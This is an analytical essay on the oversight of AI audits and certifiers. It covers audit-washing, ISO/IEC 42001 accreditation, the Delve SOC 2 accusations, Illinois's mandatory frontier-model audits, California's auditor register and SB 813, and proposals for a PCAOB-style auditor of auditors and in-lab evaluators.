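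An audit can easily cover less than its name implies. In one case, researchers described their work as an audit of systems for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, but tested only the models inside them. Such a test wouldn't reveal whether doctors misread a model's correct answers.

### Audit-washing or a first step

*Audit-washing* is critics' term for using a weak or narrow audit to make a harmful or untested system look acceptable. The audit's findings may all be true. The interview vendor, for example, could commission and pass an audit of how its software treats men and women, then advertise the product as "independently audited for bias" while the software still marks down people who stammer. Birhane and colleagues cite critical work warning that audits can become a smokescreen in this way.

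A weak audit helps slightly when it adds to other checks, but it is a serious danger when it replaces them. Suppose 100 unfair products are on sale, and employers who run their own trials would reject 60 of them and use the other 40. A certifier then begins auditing the products and wrongly passes 90% of the unfair ones. If employers buy only certified software and still run their trials, 36 unfair products get through (0.9 × 40). If they trust the certificate and stop the trials, 90 get through. The same danger arises when regulators decide that a law is unnecessary because an industry already has a certificate.

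Defenders of weak audits reply that they can lead to stricter ones. A first audit makes a company collect data, keep records and appoint someone to answer questions, all of which a stricter auditor can use later. The supporter of New York's law who compared it to a first pancake argued that a first audit also trains auditors and reveals which rules are too vague. A standard that nearly every company would fail might attract no applicants, at least while certification is voluntary.

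The evidence from Gujarat's pollution audits is mixed. The state had required audits for more than a decade before the experiment there, and auditors were still reporting most readings above the pollution limits as compliant. Time alone hadn't made the system strict, but the researchers could reform it quickly because the legal duty, the audit firms and the measuring methods already existed.

Disasters can also force improvements that routine audits don't. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,100 factory workers, many global retailers, under intense public pressure, agreed to a legally binding programme to pay for fire safety and structural repairs in their suppliers' factories, according to Short and colleagues. This is weak support for the first-step argument, because the stricter system came only after the deaths that such a system should have prevented.

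Researchers could test both arguments. If weak audits are a first step, the same companies should face harder requirements a few years later, more of them should fail at first, and independent tests should show that their products have improved. If weak audits are mainly a cover, the requirements will stay the same, companies will cite their certificates when they oppose stricter rules, and buyers will do fewer checks of their own. A scheme's owner could make the first outcome more likely by publishing a timetable for tougher requirements before issuing any certificates. Companies would then know that the lenient version was temporary, and outsiders could see whether the owner kept to the timetable.

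### Testing ISO/IEC 42001

None of the research on AI audits described above links ISO/IEC 42001 certification to fewer incidents. The scoping review wasn't designed to find such a link, since it excluded the texts of ISO standards and ended its search about a year after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. The standard is also new, and its earliest certificates are nearly three years old.

Counting incidents would be a poor way to test whether certification changes conduct. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control for letting people report harm, so a company that follows the standard may record more incidents because it has started collecting reports, while a company that ignores complaints will record few. Serious incidents are also rare, so a study would have to be very large. If 5% of uncertified companies have one in a year and certification cuts this to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 companies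 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers would need far fewer vendors if they tested the products directly. Suppose the gap in scores for people who stammer has a standard deviation of 3 points across vendors. With about 140 vendors in each group, researchers would have the same 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 1 point. The testers would have to measure every product before and after certification, and shouldn't know which vendors had certificates.

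If more companies applied for subsidised certification than a government could afford to fund, it could choose among them by lottery, which would also deal with selection. Researchers would then compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners that failed the audit or never finished it. Leaving those out would bring selection back, because the remaining winners would be the ones that had found the standard easiest to meet.

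## Who oversees auditors and certifiers

Until someone runs such a trial, an employer deciding how far to trust an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to look at who checks the certifier. This is usually an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB, one of several competing accreditation bodies in the United States.

### Accreditation step by step

A certification body that wants accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 applies to UKAS and sends in its procedures. UKAS's assessors compare these with ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, checking, for example, how the certifier calculates audit time, chooses auditors and handles conflicts of interest. They then visit its offices, interview staff and read files from past audits. A file should show what evidence the auditors gathered and why a colleague agreed to issue the certificate.

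The assessors can't tell from files how auditors behave in front of a client, so they also watch an audit, which they call *witnessing*. At the interview vendor, they would sit in the room while the certifier's auditors questioned the engineers. If the auditors accepted the vendor's 8-point limit without asking where it came from, the assessors could record a fault against the certifier, but not against the vendor. The certifier has to correct its faults before UKAS accredits it.

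UKAS returns at intervals to read more files and watch more audits. It can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation, or reduce its scope. Accreditation is generally voluntary, so a certifier that loses it can usually go on selling certificates. Buyers therefore have to check whether a certifier is accredited. The UK government points to CertCheck, an online UKAS service for finding accredited certifiers.

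Accreditation bodies check one another too. Teams from several countries evaluate each body, and the bodies that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. An employer in Germany can therefore rely on a certifier that UKAS accredited. This saves certifiers from getting accredited again in every country, but one lax body can make certificates less reliable everywhere.

Sampling limits what the assessors can find. Suppose a certifier does 400 audits a year and one careless auditor does 10 of them. If UKAS witnesses 4 audits chosen at random, it has about a 10% chance of seeing that auditor. If it also reads 20 files, it has about a 40% chance of reading at least one of that auditor's. Even then, the assessor has to notice the fault, and auditors probably take more care when someone is watching.

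Certifiers pay UKAS for their accreditation, so UKAS has a conflict of interest similar to the one it checks for in them. But UKAS is Britain's only national accreditation body, so a certifier can't threaten to leave as easily as the interview vendor can. Where accreditation bodies compete, a certifier can more easily look for a lenient one.

Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is still new. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certifiers were close to accreditation, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic. Twelve more were applying. Some of these certifiers may already have held accreditation from another country's body. UKAS was witnessing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India, and had formed a committee of experts to define good certification of AI management. By 2026, accreditation bodies had a common standard for judging certifiers, ISO/IEC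 42006, but assessors still have few years of past audits to compare a certifier's work with.

### The Delve accusations

SOC 2 reports on data security have a different system of oversight. Licensed accountants sign them, state boards license the accountants, and other accountants periodically review a sample of each firm's work. In March 2026, Delve, a company that sells compliance software, faced accusations that its customers had received nearly identical SOC 2 reports and that auditors had signed them without proper review. Delve denied the accusations.

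Whatever the truth about Delve, a scheme like the one its accusers describe could survive for a long time because most people in the chain see only one report. Suppose a firm gives 300 customers the same text with the names changed. Each customer reads its own report and shows it, usually in confidence, to its own buyers. A reviewer who checks three of the 300 for the required parts might pass them all, but would notice the copying within minutes by comparing two of them side by side.

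Some similarity between reports is innocent, since they follow a standard format and small software companies protect their data in similar ways. The details of the testing should still differ, such as which employees' access the auditor checked, on what dates, and what faults the auditor found. If a careful auditor found at least one fault at 30% of clients, the chance of twenty clean reports in a row would be less than one in a thousand (0.7²⁰).

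The auditor who signs should be the first to catch such a scheme, by refusing to sign without testing the evidence. If the auditor fails to do so, the accountants who review the firm and the board that licenses it should catch it. Buyers are badly placed to do it. An auditor is also under more pressure when a software seller supplies the clients, because losing a seller that sends 100 clients a year would hurt the auditor more than losing any one client.

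AI certification could fail in the same way, because software can write a convincing risk assessment for any company. An accreditation body could require certifiers to submit all their audit reports electronically, then run a program to look for copied findings. This would cost little and cover every audit, whereas witnessing covers only a few.

### Why Britain began with people

The UK government's roadmap put certifying individual auditors ahead of certifying procedures or accrediting firms, mainly because the government judged the market too young for the other two.

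It thought certifying procedures would be premature, slow and expensive. It cited a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. Small assurance firms would probably suffer most from such delays. But certified procedures would make different firms' work more consistent and could help British firms sell abroad. BSI already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets using technical standards, so that another tester could repeat the work.

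The government saw no practical way to write one set of accreditation requirements for all assurance firms, because their services vary so much and few standards exist on which to base accreditation. It considered certifying the firms' own management systems the most feasible option in the near term. But such a certificate would have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, since a firm can follow its procedures and still do poor tests.

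Professional certification also has to wait for a skills framework and a code of ethics, which a BCS-led consortium is writing. The government thought it might be premature to set up a regulator and a binding professional standard now. Writing the framework and code first makes sense for a field that employs an estimated 12,500 people and hasn't yet agreed on what they should know. It is also harder for an individual to escape a bad record than for a firm, which can close and reopen under another name.

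Certifying individuals does more for competence than for honesty. The auditors in Gujarat had the required degrees and still reported false readings, and licensed accountants sign SOC 2 reports. When a manager wants to keep a client, even a well-qualified employee needs someone outside the firm to review the finished audit.

### Illinois requires the audit

American states have started to legislate on these questions, beginning with Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, as Zimmermann reported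 in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

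The audit covers only compliance with the act's section on the framework and related disclosures, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes it as covering the whole act. The developer's duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them.

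The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, explain the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of it, and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

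The developer sets much of the standard it is audited against, as the interview vendor did with its 8-point limit. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a developer that chooses a lenient threshold and keeps to it could get a good report. The act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has grounds to challenge a developer that describes its models as safer than they are.

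The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The act doesn't explicitly let the auditor test a model. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets and model weights, but an inspector rechecking the audit a year later might find little on file.

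The act sets few rules on who can be an auditor. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credits like those METR used for its OpenAI inquiry would count. It doesn't require auditors to rotate, and no public body approves them. The penalties apply only to developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. It is also no more than the cost of an AAL-2 audit, which Brundage and colleagues put at $1 million or more. Fear of bad publicity will probably do more than the fine to make developers comply.

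### California registers the auditors

California did almost the reverse. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). They regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one.

AB 1405 creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" must register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so it probably would not include an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

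To register, an auditor supplies contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any certifications, and descriptions of its services and procedures. It doesn't have to pass an exam or show any experience. The state must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. But advertisements have to display the registration number, and some clients will surely mistake it for an endorsement.

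The rules on conduct are stricter than those on entry. A registered auditor can't audit its own work or accept a client in which it has an interest that would impair its judgement. It must wait 12 months before assigning someone to audit a former employer on matters that person was responsible for. The auditor must describe the limits of the audit in its report, including gaps in access, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. An overseer could use those documents to look for copied findings or untested claims.

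Auditors are not allowed to look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor can join the client right after signing a favourable report, and the prospect of a job may influence the report even if nobody mentions it.

The state may investigate when it receives a complaint. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the attorney general. It can also remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem. New York's experience suggests that the state will receive few useful complaints. The client receives the report, and a client with an undeservedly good one has no reason to complain. Strict auditors are more likely to draw complaints. The law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, and they may be the state's best source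 of information.

The law treats licensed accountants separately. Those who follow their profession's own rules count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and reporting, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids two sets of rules for the same firm. It also means that people who know accounting will judge complaints that may depend on whether someone tested a model properly.

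The cost could matter to small firms. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If the final version costs as much and 100 auditors split the cost equally, each will pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year.

### What remained of SB 813

The second law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for the title of *independent verification organisation* (IVO), which recognises expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The title is optional, unlike the register, which is compulsory for anyone who sells covered audits. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the client's control. IVOs can charge market rates, but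 their fee can't depend on the result. They must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, and the state must write procedures for suspending them or ending their designation.

Successive drafts removed most of the bill's force. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that certification was at first a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The next version dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission to designate IVOs. By June 2026, the bill also required the commission to develop standards for assessing AI systems. The legislature removed the commission in August.

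In the final version, a company's audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This attracts companies with unsound products much less than an exemption from liability would, because an injured person can still argue that the audit was poor or that the company ignored its findings. It also gives careful companies less reason to seek an audit.

| | Illinois | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
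|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody; the developer chooses | A state agency, for auditors that want the title | Nobody tests competence, but auditors must register |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other; fee can't depend on the result | Freedom from client control; fee can't depend on the result | No impairing interests or audits of own work; 12-month gap for a client's former staff |
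| Auditor's duties | Signed report on compliance and internal controls | Yearly report on methods and funding | Signed report to the client; records kept for ten years |
| Sanctions on the auditor | None specific to auditors | Suspension or loss of the title | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
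| What the auditee gains | Avoids fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Evidence it can use in court | A report from an auditor who must follow the state's rules |

California's title may come too late for a developer to use it as evidence of competence when choosing its first Illinois auditor. California only has to publish the criteria by the day the Illinois duty begins. Designating the first IVOs may take months longer, and the register opens a year later. Virginia is further behind. Its legislature ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, and in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

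### A duty without a profession

The sharpest criticism of the Illinois law is of its requirement that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have demonstrated competence. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses, argues in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier safety audits have no recognised standards, licences or methods, so developers could be fined for failing to do the impossible. It wanted the legislature to drop the audit or first study whether anyone could carry it out. Part of the testimony attacks a ban on "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and rules on child safety, neither of which is among the duties in the text that passed.

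This criticism is right about standards and licences, but it overstates the difficulty of the task. The Illinois auditor must check whether a company published certain documents, followed its own framework and gave senior staff enough authority to carry it out. Governance auditors already do similar work. The act also counts experience of employing or contracting with frontier safety experts as part of an auditor's competence, so a firm can combine people who know how to audit with people who know how models fail. Evaluators such as METR have worked inside frontier developers, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered limited-assurance audits achievable. It would be much harder to judge whether the framework's risk thresholds are good enough, but the act doesn't clearly require anyone to do that.

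Supporters compare the new auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on a client's figures. Transparency Coalition, a campaign group whose experts advised lawmakers on the bills, cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after Enron as evidence that the penalty for fraud is severe. Congress still created a regulator for auditors after that collapse.

The case for California's laws is that companies will hire better auditors if they can tell who is competent. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, called the two bills complementary parts of a durable framework. SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that outside experts could adapt standards quickly as the technology changes. He was discussing a draft under which a commission would have published those standards. Under the final law, working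 groups help identify standards and criteria, and they must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and also published the interviews with Chowdhury and Brown about the difficulty of judging evaluators.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. It points out that the law doesn't require an IVO to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. This is a serious flaw in a title meant to reassure buyers, though the agency can put such requirements in its criteria. The alliance also warns that companies may feel obliged to buy audits if courts treat them as relevant, and that the law doesn't explain who decides which standards count as "identified". It would prefer companies to assess their own systems'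 impact, which is useful but lets each company decide what to leave out.

The alliance wants the state to decide which uses of AI need an audit before it builds a system for approving auditors. NetChoice wants that system in place before there is any duty to hire auditors. Each order is reasonable alone, but a state that followed both could never start. In practice, the demand for audits and the supply of auditors will probably have to grow together. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that even experts find it hard to build tests that measure what they are supposed to, a problem that neither order solves.

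### What auditors asked for

Lawmakers could have consulted the auditors' own wishes. In their 2022 survey of the field, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini combined a questionnaire with interviews and made six recommendations:

- Owners and operators of AI systems should have to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
- People should be told when an algorithm is involved in a decision about them.
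- Auditors or companies should have to disclose the main findings so that others can review them.
- Audits should take account of real harm, with a standard way to report incidents.
- The people most likely to suffer harm should take part in the audit.
- Someone should formally evaluate the auditors, and possibly accredit them.

Illinois adopts part of this list. It makes audits compulsory, publishes their findings in redacted form and will set up a way for the public and developers to report critical incidents. It leaves others to write the "clearly defined standards". California has begun to evaluate auditors. Neither state gives the people whom AI might harm a part in the audit, and SB 813 only tells the agency to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate". The Illinois audit does even less for the job applicant, because it covers catastrophic risks and not unfair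 interview scores.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets must register with the PCAOB. It sets standards for them, examines the working papers from completed audits it selects, and can fine or bar firms and individuals. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't cut off the PCAOB's income.

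A PCAOB inspection goes further than accreditation because the inspector asks whether the auditor had enough evidence for a particular conclusion, and the auditor has to answer. Accreditation bodies mostly assess whether a certifier is able to do good work, and the certifier can withdraw. The inspection resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, except that the inspector re-examines the auditor's judgement instead of measuring the emissions again. For an audit of a frontier developer, an inspector could ask which servers the auditor never looked at, why a worrying result in the draft was missing from the final report, and whether the client had asked for the change.

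The PCAOB is powerful because listed companies must have an audit and must use a registered firm. Illinois and California each have one of these two requirements. Illinois requires developers to have an audit but lets them use anyone who seems competent, while California requires auditors to register, though they may have no clients who need an audit. A state that combined the two could add inspections later, provided the working papers existed. Illinois would first have to limit developers' right to forbid note-taking.

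The main obstacle to overseeing AI auditors is that the field is small. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, and anyone inspecting them would have to come from the same small group of experts, who have often worked together. Barring one bad auditor might leave a developer with nobody to hire, so the regulator would be reluctant to do it. Adding inspectors would also give more people access to secrets that thieves want.

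### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some AI developers want more than a yearly audit. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, with power to block a release. He said the tests should cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

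Anthropic published a framework alongside this essay, which the Assembly committee quotes at length. The framework would require a developer to engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the most capable models and question the company. It would then publish its own review, including its opinion of any redactions and of how large the risks are. The developer generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. These requirements are stronger than those of the Illinois act, under which the developer publishes the report and makes the redactions.

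In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called for legislation that would also put evaluators inside the laboratories. Such access can reveal faults like the bug that METR's employee found in Anthropic's monitoring system. The proposal is more credible because the rules would apply to Amodei's own company, though a large developer can bear the cost more easily than a smaller rival.

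Evaluators who work in a developer's offices for months need more oversight than those who only visit. They depend on the developer for workspace, system access and answers to their questions, and they may come to see its staff as colleagues or later take jobs there. A law could require the evaluators' own organisation to rotate them between developers, and give a regulator the right to interview them without the developer present. It could also require a developer to give the regulator a reason for removing an evaluator, because evaluators are most likely to lose access just after finding something serious.
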